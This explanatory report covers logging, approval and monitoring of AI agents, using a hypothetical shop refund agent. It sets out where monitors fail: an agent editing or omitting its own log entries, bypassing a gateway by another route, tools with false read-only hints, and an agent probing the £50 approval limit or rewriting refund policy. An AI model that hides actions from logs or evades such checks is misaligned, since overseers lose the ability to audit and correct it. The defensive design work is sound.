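The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts several drafts on making records trustworthy and tracing authority. *AI-Auth* (2026) requires a unique and stable identifier for every agent. A working-group draft called AIMS has since replaced a later version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. For delegation, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) relies on existing methods such as token exchange, in which a program trades its token, a digital permission, for a new one to use with the next service. The new token can name both the person who gave the authority and the agent now using it. All these drafts are works in progress,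 and the shop isn't required to follow any of them.

A valid identity doesn't prove that anyone approved a particular payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a click on "confirm", but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, had no record of an approval. The firm's policy required approval from that server, so the email violated it, whatever the user meant by the click.

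The shop could apply the same rule to refunds. The clerk would approve "order 5102, £40" through a separate server, and the payment gateway would compare that approval with the agent's request before paying. If the agent then asked to refund order 5120, the gateway would refuse. This check would miss the error if the model had already put the wrong order number on the clerk's screen, because the approval and the request would match. Logs built to the AIMS draft might not reveal the error either. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so an entry could record a refund without the order or the card.

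### Four places to record

The usefulness of a record also depends on who wrote it. An agent with only the shop's three refund tools cannot edit its own log, but one that can run code on the machine where the log is stored might be able to. A bug in the harness can also drop entries.

| Place | What a record there covers | What it lacks | What the agent could omit or alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | Model inputs and outputs, proposals, the start of other agents | Proof that an action took effect | Any entry, if its tools can write to the log; calls made outside the framework |
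| Gateway between agent and tools | Every call through it, with identity, details and reply | Memory reads and reasoning inside the framework | Calls by another route, if it has the passwords for one |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The meaning of a connection, such as which order it concerned | Little, unless it has administrator rights |
| System acted upon | Changes that took effect, by whatever route | The reason, and the agent's name if the account is shared | Only the descriptions it sends with a request |

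Mishra and Sharad compare several ways to build the gateway. A library inside the agent's program is easy to install but gives only "best-effort" coverage. A separate program that handles the agent's network traffic is much harder to bypass if network rules block every other route. Services that the organisation controls can also log events themselves, which gives the most precise description of what happened. *aiAuthZ* (2026) is an authorisation service that runs on a different machine from the agent and keeps the keys and rules there, so an attacker who takes over the agent doesn't gain control of the log.

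Recording by the operating system is less developed. *Right to History* (2026) proposes an operating-system recorder, PunkGo, and claims to be the first to combine such recording with a tamper-evident log like those used for website certificates. Such a record would help the shop most if an agent could run its own code. But if the traffic was encrypted, the record couldn't show whether a message was about a kettle or a toaster.

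Chan and colleagues noted that the company running an agent can see from its logs how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the company providing the tool can see what the tool did. The shop's auditor needs both sets of logs, because the payment provider can confirm that £40 went out but has no copy of the complaint.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Whoever writes the log, someone might change it later. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, and changing a single character in the data gives a completely different result. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. *aiAuthZ* computes it like this:

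hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, n is its sequence number, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. If someone changes the kettle refund in record 2 from £40 to £30, record 2 no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting that hash creates a mismatch at record 3, and so on to the end of the log. The chain can cover a hash of the customer's letter instead of the letter itself, so the shop can later delete the letter without breaking the chain.

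Anyone can compute SHA-256, so an administrator who controls the whole log can change record 2, recalculate every later hash and leave a chain that passes every check. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes the last three of 1,000 records, the remaining 997 still form a valid chain. To catch such tampering, *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, lets the checker compare the log with a latest hash and a record count stored elsewhere. It also supports using a secret key in the hash calculation, so that an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't recalculate the hashes.

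The outside copy has to be beyond the control of whoever runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes, an outsider still has to trust the operator if the operator also runs that log. The copy could go to, for example, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. A simpler option is for the shop to email the latest hash and the record count to its auditor every hour. The auditor could then detect the deletion of any record written before the last email, but not of records written since.

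A Merkle tree reduces the data and computation needed to prove that one record belongs to a large log. The program hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. A million records need 20 rounds, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. To show that the kettle refund is among them, the shop hands over that record and 20 neighbouring hashes, which total 640 bytes. The auditor recomputes the path to the root and compares the result with the root she received earlier. She doesn't need to see any other customer's refund. With a simple chain, she would have to recompute every hash from the kettle refund to the latest entry. *Right to History* cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 KB.

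*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) combines the two structures in a system that supplies operational data to agents. The program that produces the records groups them into batches, computes a Merkle root for each batch, links the batch to the one before, and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal records missing from the middle, and a separately stored checkpoint reveals records missing from the end. He and Yu tampered with the stored data in 500 trials, and the system detected every change. However, they assume that the software producing the records does not falsify them, and they make no claim about events that never reached it.

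### Events that never reached the log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident recorder, says it doesn't try to guarantee completeness. A hash chain protects whatever the harness puts into it, including false entries. Zhao cites a preprint, *Hearsay*, in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log a harness kept about itself. The harness's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. This was a small test with planted faults, but the hash chain's result is expected because its hashes are correct for the false record.

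Zhao also proves the point with an argument much like Mishra and Sharad's. In one version of a month, the payment agent issues 212 refunds, all approved; in another, it issues the same 212 plus an unapproved one that it doesn't log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so she can't safely confirm that every refund had approval. A single logged refund without approval can disprove that claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. If the shop has lost an hour of that record, a missing approval from that hour doesn't show whether the refund was approved.

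Pathak and Jain have each agent sign its spans with a key stored in a security chip. The signature makes it hard for another program to write spans in the agent's name, but it doesn't guarantee that their contents are true. To detect missing spans, they first tried raising an alarm when there were too few events. This caught only 71% of omissions because many agents legitimately work in bursts. Another way to look for omissions is to learn what a normal sequence of events looks like.

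A hidden Markov model can detect events missing from a log. In this statistical model, an agent moves through unobserved phases, each of which makes certain events more likely. For example, a refund agent might look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. If the log contains the order lookup and the message but no refund, the model gives the sequence a low probability and raises an alarm. After training on 8,000 normal runs, the model detected 92.3% of omissions.

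Pathak and Jain attribute the misses mainly to retries and fallback steps that were absent from the training data. This is odd, because an unfamiliar sequence should get a low probability and set off the alarm. They set the alarm threshold at the 5th percentile of the training scores, so about one normal sequence in twenty falls below it. If the shop's live traffic resembled the training data, 200 refunds a day would produce roughly ten false alarms. And if the agent logged nothing about an extra refund, the model would have no sequence to score.

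Comparing the agent's log with the payment provider's list is simpler and would catch that case. Zhao recommends checking in both directions. A refund that appears only on the provider's list is an action that nobody recorded, while one that appears only in the log may be an invented entry or a payment that failed after the tool had reported success. The harness should send its own action number with each payment, so staff can match the records by number instead of guessing from times and amounts.

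Suppose the provider lists 213 refunds from `shop-payments` and the payment agent's log contains 212, with every hash correct. The payment agent may have skipped an entry, but the returns agent uses the same account and could have issued the extra refund. Zhao gives the example of a fourth email from a shared account, and concludes that nobody can tell who sent it without another record. If each agent had its own account, the provider's list would show which one issued the refund. The comparison would still miss refunds given as store credit, so the shop would need to check its voucher system in the same way.

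## How should logging and monitoring change as autonomy rises?

The shop's manager wants to let the refund agent pay refunds under £50 without a clerk's approval. The approval step lets a clerk refuse a refund before the money leaves, and it creates a record outside the agent of who agreed and what they saw. To stay as well protected without these approvals, the shop needs another way to stop a wrong refund and other evidence that a refund was right.

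That assumes the clerk was checking the requests. If the clerk approved every one without reading it, the rule protected the shop less than people there thought, and the shop loses very little by dropping it.

### When an approval is only a click

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action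 before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. A system that required both to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results as it made the automated check the default, so someone else should repeat the test. The testers also had little to lose if a command damaged files that weren't theirs. Willison (2026), a blogger on AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the automated check also let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm. A shop could apply his advice by keeping only enough money for a day's refunds in the account the agent pays from.

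It seems common for developers to review an agent's code carefully but approve its actions carelessly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The answers were self-reported, and some of those actions may have been harmless. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than the rest, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests. Companies shouldn't count on warnings to make the people who approve actions more careful.

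People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set standing rules in advance. The published figures imply that the first group blocked roughly 60% of the overreach.

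Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, more than a third of which were wrong. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A clerk who handles refunds all day, nearly all of them correct, is in a situation more like that of the testers.

What the question asks also matters. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. Users who reject a plan have evidently read it, though they may prefer another approach rather than think the plan is dangerous. So the clerk is more likely to think about "Does this photo show the kettle from order 5102?" than about "Run refund tool?"

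A recorded click proves to an auditor that someone with authority agreed, but not that this person looked at the complaint. The harness could also record how long the request was on the screen and whether the clerk opened the complaint. An approval after 0.8 seconds with the complaint unopened is good evidence that the clerk didn't read it. A long delay is weaker evidence that the clerk did, because they may have been away from the screen.

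A better test is to plant wrong refunds among the real ones and have the gateway block them even if a clerk approves them. If the clerks catch three out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 3% to 38%. That is too wide to compare clerks, but the manager can still conclude that most wrong refunds get past them.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as Claude Code users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often.

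| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

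Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but do it differently, by watching it and stepping in when necessary. The figures could have other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked. The auto-approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

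More interruptions also don't mean that users caught more harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figures also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making automatic checks the default, so current habits have probably changed.

Interrupting an agent works well in programming because a developer can test code and restore an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. The shop's refund tool, however, takes only 0.3 seconds, so a clerk who notices a wrong refund on the screen can only stop the next one. The shop could hold every payment for ten minutes to give a clerk time to cancel it. Payments would then go through unless someone cancelled them, so the log would have to record whether a clerk was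 on duty with the screen open. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether a clerk had allowed a refund or never seen it.

People also supervise agents less on more complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. A model classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares may be lower.

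The agent itself can also pause to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that it may not be asking at the right moments. The shop should log these questions with their answers, because the clerk can authorise an action by answering. If the agent asks whether to refund both kettles and the clerk types "yes", that reply approves the second £40 refund.

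### Two scales of autonomy

Numbered levels of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each of which describes the user's role. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents agents already on the market, uses the same scale and includes only products at level 2 or above.

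| Level | User's role | What it could mean in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work, and the agent helps on request | The clerk handles the complaint and asks the agent for a summary of the order |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The clerk decides on the refund while the agent drafts the letter |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks whether a scratch counts as damage, then continues |
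| 4 | Approver: deals with obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The agent asks only about refunds over £50 |
| 5 | Observer: reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent pays refunds all night |

The user has fewer ways to stop the agent at higher levels of this scale. At level 2, the clerk can take over the task at any time. At level 3, the clerk may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes, and at level 5, the clerk can only use the emergency switch.

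Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the shop is the customer. She may want a refund she isn't entitled to, so her involvement is no safeguard, and the shop has to apply the scale to the clerk instead. The definition also allows the user to be another AI agent, so a payment agent that consults a second agent before every refund could count as level 3 without a person seeing anything. For monitoring, the shop should count only human involvement.

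The levels describe what the user may do, which can differ from what the user actually does. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and they note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead has similar risks to one that needs none. The wording of the levels can also be hard to apply. Wu and colleagues first used the five levels in their questionnaire, but people in the pilot found them slow and difficult to interpret, so the final version replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

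AWS sorts agents into four scopes by what they may change and whether a person has to approve it. Its framework lists what to audit and log for each scope.

| Scope | What the agent may do | Audit and logging |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and recommend, along fixed paths | Local activity logs, change tracking, integrity monitoring, policy enforcement |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes that a person has approved | Human decision audit trails, agent recommendation logging, approval process tracking |
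| 3. Supervised agency | Act without further approval once a person has started it | Comprehensive action logging, reasoning chain capture, extended session tracking |
| 4. Full agency | Start by itself and run continuously | Continuous behavioural logging, pattern analysis, predictive monitoring, automated incident correlation |

The list fits the argument about approvals. The records for Scope 2 are mostly about the person's decision. At Scope 3 the person no longer makes that decision, and AWS asks for complete records of the agent's actions and reasoning instead. But in the framework's overview page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS expects people to spend more time on regular audits at the higher scopes.

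AWS doesn't say whether each scope keeps the records of the scopes below it. The shop should assume it does, because a Scope 3 agent can still ask a person for guidance, and the shop needs a record of the answer. A reasoning chain is also weaker evidence than an approval, because it comes from the same model that chose the refund.

AWS sells tools for this kind of logging, and it gives no data on whether companies that follow the framework have fewer incidents or discover them sooner. The list is a reasonable starting point from experienced engineers, but it is not a tested standard.

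AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* puts a system in Scope 3 or higher, rather than Scope 2, if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action. Once the shop's agent can issue refunds under £50 without approval, it is in Scope 3, even if clerks still approve most of the money refunded. It would also be in Scope 3 if clerks approved every refund but the agent could email customers without approval, because sending an email changes something outside the agent.

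### The refund agent in five settings

The shop could run its agent in five ways, each with more autonomy than the one before. The table's columns largely follow *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which names real-time monitoring, steering and later auditing as the main practices of oversight. Entries in plain type come from AWS's framework, and entries in italics are inferences for this shop.

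| Setting | Records | Live checks | Stopping power | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (Scope 1) | Local activity logs; *which orders the agent opened for which complaint* | Validation of inputs at each step; *block on orders from other customers* | Fixed time and resource limits; *the clerk can ignore its advice* | Comparison of actual and expected paths; *sample of advice that clerks rejected* |
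| Approval of every refund (Scope 2) | Recommendation, human decision, approval process; *copy of the clerk's screen* | Approval of each change, with an expiry time; *match between approval and payment* | *The clerk can refuse* | *Planted wrong refunds, approval rate and time per clerk* |
| Approval above £50 (Scope 3) | Every action; *the rule that let each small refund through* | Approval only at escalation points; *order match, totals per customer and per day* | *The manager can set the limit to £0* | *Random sample below £50, and all refunds just under it* |
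| Free action once started (Scope 3) | Every action, reasoning chain, whole session; *who started the task* | Real-time monitoring against a baseline of normal behaviour; *order match before every payment* | Automatic kill switch, intervention during the run; *hold on outgoing payments* | Regular check against the original objectives; *daily comparison with the payment provider's list* |
| Self-starting (Scope 4) | Continuous behavioural log; *the event that triggered each run* | Automatic anomaly detection; *hourly cap on money and on runs* | Human override the agent can't tamper with, automatic halt at low confidence; *withdrawal of the payment key* | Systematic testing, human and automated reviews; *check of each type of trigger* |

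A read-only agent can still do damage. It can show a clerk the wrong customer's address, or recommend a mistaken refund for order 5120 that the clerk then pays by hand. The payment provider's record would name only the clerk, so the shop needs a log of the agent's recommendation to explain the mistake. To keep the agent read-only, the shop must also remove its tool for writing to customers or have a clerk send its drafts.

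When clerks approve every refund, AWS recommends that each approval carry a digital signature and an expiry time. Without an expiry time, the agent could use a 10:22 approval in the afternoon, after another clerk has already sent the customer a new kettle. If approvals expired after an hour, for example, the gateway would reject the old approval and request a new one.

The £50 limit saves the clerks work, but it may not make them read the remaining requests more carefully. In Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had mostly set their rules to "ask", and they themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The study doesn't explain why they approved so many, though having set a rule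 may have made them feel protected. The sessions were too short to show what a limit does for a clerk who would otherwise face 200 requests in a day.

Suppose 170 of those 200 refunds are under £50 and an approval takes 30 seconds. The limit frees 85 minutes of clerks' time a day, enough to review 20 small refunds for about four minutes each. If 1% of the small refunds are wrong, this sample will contain one about every five days. The sample helps the manager estimate the error rate, but the live checks have to stop wrong refunds. The manager should also count refunds between £45 and £50. If their number doubles after the change, customers or the agent may have learned where the limit is.

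With free action, a clerk opens the complaint and the agent does the rest, whatever the size of the refund. The shop now depends on its kill switch, so it should test what the switch stops. Ending the agent's program doesn't cancel refunds already queued at the gateway, so the switch should also hold outgoing payments. The log should record who used the switch, when, and which payments were under way. If the agent passes a doubtful case to a clerk, AWS wants the handoff to include what the agent tried, why it is uncertain and which options it recommends, so that the clerk doesn't have to start the investigation again.

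An agent that starts its own runs also acts without a customer complaint. Suppose it reads a warehouse report that a batch of 400 kettles arrived damaged and refunds every buyer. The rule that only the person who placed the order can complain would have stopped the toaster refund, but it doesn't help here because nobody has complained. The shop needs to log the report, its version and the condition that started the run, and to check that the report is correct. Without that check, a typing error in the batch number would cost £16,000 at £40 a kettle. A cap of £1,000 an hour would limit the loss after two hours to £2,000.

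The two scales differ on what people can do at this point. In Feng and colleagues' scale, an observer can only read the log and switch off the agent. AWS wants people to be able to guide the agent and correct its course even at Scope 4. The shop would do better to follow AWS, because with only an off switch it would have to either let a doubtful run continue or stop every refund.

AWS recommends reducing autonomy automatically when a security alarm goes off. Claude Code's automated mode already does this by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. At the shop, though, an alarm on a busy day would send 200 refunds to clerks who are out of practice, just when careful reading matters most. It may be better to send them only the refunds that resemble the one that caused the alarm.

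The setting can also change without the manager deciding to change it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If clerks can do the same, the official setting is of little use for working out what happened to a particular refund. The harness should therefore record the approval rule actually in force with every action.

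### Autonomy or stakes?

Autonomy may be the wrong basis for deciding how closely to monitor an agent, because some agents can work alone for years without hurting anyone, while an agent with little autonomy can do harm on its first request. Anthropic asked a model to score nearly a million tool calls for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatic system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and displaying patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough and come from the company's own model, but they show that a ranking by autonomy can differ greatly from a ranking by risk.

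Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases how much live monitoring an agent needs on the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and its affordances, which are the things its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The report counts financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible, so two of the refund agent's three tools fall into this most serious category, although the shop may sometimes get money back. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so averages across all agents are of little use for judging this one.

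In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) complain that companies choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. They compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. They want heavier monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership's report, so the two works aren't independent support for the same view.

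They also advise against logging every reasoning step and tool call because of the cost. That conflicts with AWS's advice for Scope 3. The shop can partly follow both by keeping a full record of every refund, which takes little space, and storing the reasoning only for refunds that a rule blocked or a person questioned.

The case for stakes is right that autonomy alone can't set the level of monitoring. But autonomy determines who can still intervene, while stakes determine how much it matters if nobody does. A rough formula for the shop's daily loss from wrong refunds shows how the two combine:

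loss = N × e × (1 − c) × L

Here N is the number of refunds a day, e is the share the agent gets wrong, c is the share of those errors that a person or system stops before payment, and L is the loss from each error that gets through. L depends on the stakes and on how easily a payment can be reversed. Autonomy mostly affects c, because it determines whether a clerk sees the refund before it is paid.

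With 200 refunds a day, 1% of them wrong, and a loss of £40 on each wrong one, the shop loses £80 a day if no one catches the errors. A clerk who catches 60%, roughly the rate in Yan's study, reduces the loss to £32. A clerk who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, reduces it only to £69. Removing approval therefore costs the shop £48 a day with the first clerk and £11 with the second. If the agent handled refunds of £4,000, both figures would be 100 times as high, and if it only reported delivery dates, both would be close to zero. Neither catch rate comes from a refund desk, so the shop would have to measure its own.

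The Partnership's report also accounts for autonomy. Before discussing stakes, it limits its scope to the upper levels of agents, which act on their own over several steps. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind plan in which monitoring also depends on the model's capability and is stricter for models that are better at evading detection or causing harm.

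Since L and c differ between tools, the shop can set the level of monitoring for each tool separately. The agent can look up orders freely with an ordinary log, while every refund goes through a check before payment. Per-tool settings can still miss harm from a series of permitted steps, as with the five £45 refunds on one order. If the agent reads one customer's address and puts it in a letter to another, only a check that compares the letter's recipient with the owner of the data would stop the disclosure.

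## How can monitoring settings be derived from declared capabilities?

The shop can choose monitoring settings for each tool by hand while its agent has only three tools. With thirty tools, or tools that change every month, it would do better to list what each tool can do in a file, called a capability manifest, and use a program to work out the settings from it.

### From manifest to settings

The refund agent's manifest, in an invented format, could look like this:

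```
1  agent: refund-agent 3.2    model: model-x-0915
2  starts_on: customer complaint
3  read_order:      effect=read  undo=n/a  reach=customer data
4  write_customer:  effect=send  undo=no   reach=outside
5  issue_refund:    effect=pay   undo=no   reach=outside  clerk_from=£50
6  shell: none
7  other_tools: deny
```

The `undo` entry records whether the shop can reverse the effect without anyone else's help. A customer may send back a mistaken £40 if the shop asks, but the shop can't count on it, so the entry on line 5 is "no".

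The program first compares the file with the tools that the harness has loaded. It then classifies each tool by effect, reversibility and reach, and applies fixed rules:

- If a tool reads personal data, the harness records which entry the agent opened and checks that it belongs to the task.
- If a tool changes something outside the agent, the harness records the proposal, the decision and the result separately, along with the outside system's own reference.
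- If the shop can't undo the effect, the check is synchronous, because a later check could only report the damage.

For the refund agent, this gives the following settings.

| Line | Records | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent and model | Both versions, on every span | The model that answers is the declared one |
| 2. Start | Complaint number | No run without a complaint |
| 3. `read_order` | Order number and its version | The order belongs to the customer who complained |
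| 4. `write_customer` | Recipient and text | Before sending: the recipient owns the data in the letter |
| 5. `issue_refund` | Proposal, decision, result, payment provider's reference | Before payment: order match, total per order, clerk's approval from £50 |
| 6. No shell | Every program the agent's process starts | Alarm at the first one |
| 7. Other tools | Blocked proposals | Refusal |

The rules determine what kind of check is needed, but not what it should verify. The program can derive from `effect=pay` and `undo=no` that a check must finish before the payment, but someone who knows the business still has to add that the payee should be the customer who complained.

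Before the agent takes its first complaint, the program should test whether the required records reach the log store. Reading the configuration isn't enough, because the agent may emit a field that a later collector drops. The harness can send a dummy refund to the payment provider's test system and then look for its record in the log store. If the order number or the policy decision is missing, the refund tool stays off. The agent can still read orders and answer customers if the records for those tools are complete.

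The same rule should apply when recording fails during the day, so a broken log can stop refunds. A shop can tolerate this because clerks can issue refunds by hand for a few hours. An agent that switches a hospital to backup power might do more harm by stopping than by running unrecorded, and its manifest should list this exception.

### Existing forms of declaration

The fullest declaration comes from research on robots. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) lets an agent act only through capability packages, each containing one skill and eight declared fields: name, interface, preconditions, postconditions, permissions, risk level, rollback (whether and how the robot can reverse the action) and environment. The environment field can, for example, restrict a skill to simulation or require approval for it. A separate layer decides whether to admit the package, then allows,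 modifies, denies or escalates the agent's request to use it. In the shop, the layer could modify a £60 refund by reducing it to the £40 the customer paid.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both checks. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from this layer, so it would hold for the shop only if the agent had no other route to the payment system. In simulation, the framework stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. No request in the logs had bypassed the checks, so the other 3.8% presumably passed them. A layer that checks every request still lets wrong ones through if its rules or the declarations are wrong. The framework also detected 61.3% of violations during execution, but this figure is no guide to real monitoring because the simulation decided each detection at random, using preset probabilities that averaged 60%.

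Declarations for software tools are much less detailed. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool can carry four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour, which a project blog post lists with their defaults (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Question | Assumed if the hint is absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes |
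| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

A refund tool only adds a payment to the books, so its developer could follow the post's advice for additive operations and honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. A client that warns only about destructive tools would then show no warning before the refund is sent. None of the hints covers how much money a tool can move or whether anyone can get it back.

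The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, version, network interfaces, capabilities and skills. The word "capabilities" is misleading, because Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* uses it for technical features such as streaming and push notifications. Each skill has a name, a description and tags. A payment agent's card could therefore list "issue refunds", but the standard skill fields have no place to state a £50 limit or whether a refund can be reversed.

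This is partly deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant to let agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. If the shop hires an outside payment agent, it can't derive settings for that agent's tools from the card, so it should treat the whole agent as a single tool that makes irreversible payments.

### How far to trust a declaration

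A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat such hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A reference page for programmers, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never use hints from an untrusted server to decide whether to use a tool.

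That leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. According to the March blog post, most clients trust any server that someone has installed. The shop can be more careful by accepting an unknown server's hint only if it makes monitoring stricter. A tool falsely marked as destructive leads to a few unnecessary approvals, but if a tool is falsely marked as read-only, the shop may lose data or money.

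Agent cards can carry an optional digital signature, which clients should verify, according to the article *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the publisher puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed field order and spacing, then signs it. Documentation from AG2, a framework for building agents, describes the signature as tying the card to a key the client already trusts. This prior trust matters because a forger can sign a false card with his own key and tell the client where to fetch that key.

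A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the card is true.

### What a single score leaves out

A company with fifty agents may prefer one number for each. *MI9*, the framework by Wang and colleagues, includes such a number, the Agency-Risk Index. It has twelve criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, with four criteria in each of three dimensions. Autonomy covers independent work over several steps, adaptability covers changes in behaviour after feedback, and continuity covers memory that lasts between sessions. The index is the average of the three dimensions, each as a share of its maximum:

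index = (autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12) / 3

An index up to 0.25 puts an agent in the lowest of four tiers, and the other boundaries are 0.50 and 0.75. Agents in higher tiers get more of MI9's controls and more frequent monitoring.

With approval required only from £50, the refund agent might get these scores.

| Dimension | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planning 2, goal management 1, use of tools 1, decision authority 2 | 6 |
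| Adaptability | Strategy 0, learning 0, response to environment 1, response to people 2 | 3 |
| Continuity | Memory 1, continuity of operation 1, state 1, accumulated knowledge 0 | 3 |

The index is 12/36, or 0.33, which is in the second tier. The clerk's role is reflected in the decision authority criterion. If a clerk had to approve every action, decision authority would score 0 and the index would be 0.28. If the agent decided everything and only reported afterwards, decision authority would score 3 and the index would be 0.36. That is still in the second tier, so the shop could remove every approval and the agent's monitoring would stay the same.

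The agent gets 0.33 whether it can pay £50 or £5,000 without a clerk, because the refund limit doesn't count. Wang and colleagues do consider potential losses and reversibility, but in a separate example of how to choose a response once an agent has caused concern. That example gives any potential loss under $10,000 the lowest risk score, so a single refund of either size would again count the same.

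The stated reason for weighting the dimensions equally is that an autonomous agent that never adapts poses different risks from an adaptive one without memory. Averaging the scores loses that difference, because an agent with 12 points for autonomy alone gets 0.33, and so does one with 12 points for adaptability alone.

The paper's example is a customer-support agent that starts rewriting the refund policy during live chats, which raises its index to 0.71. The formula can't produce 0.71, because the index moves in steps of 1/36 and jumps from 0.69 to 0.72. The shop's agent would also get a milder response if it did the same. Even with maximum scores for goal management, decision authority and strategy, it would reach 18 points, or 0.50, which is still in the second tier.

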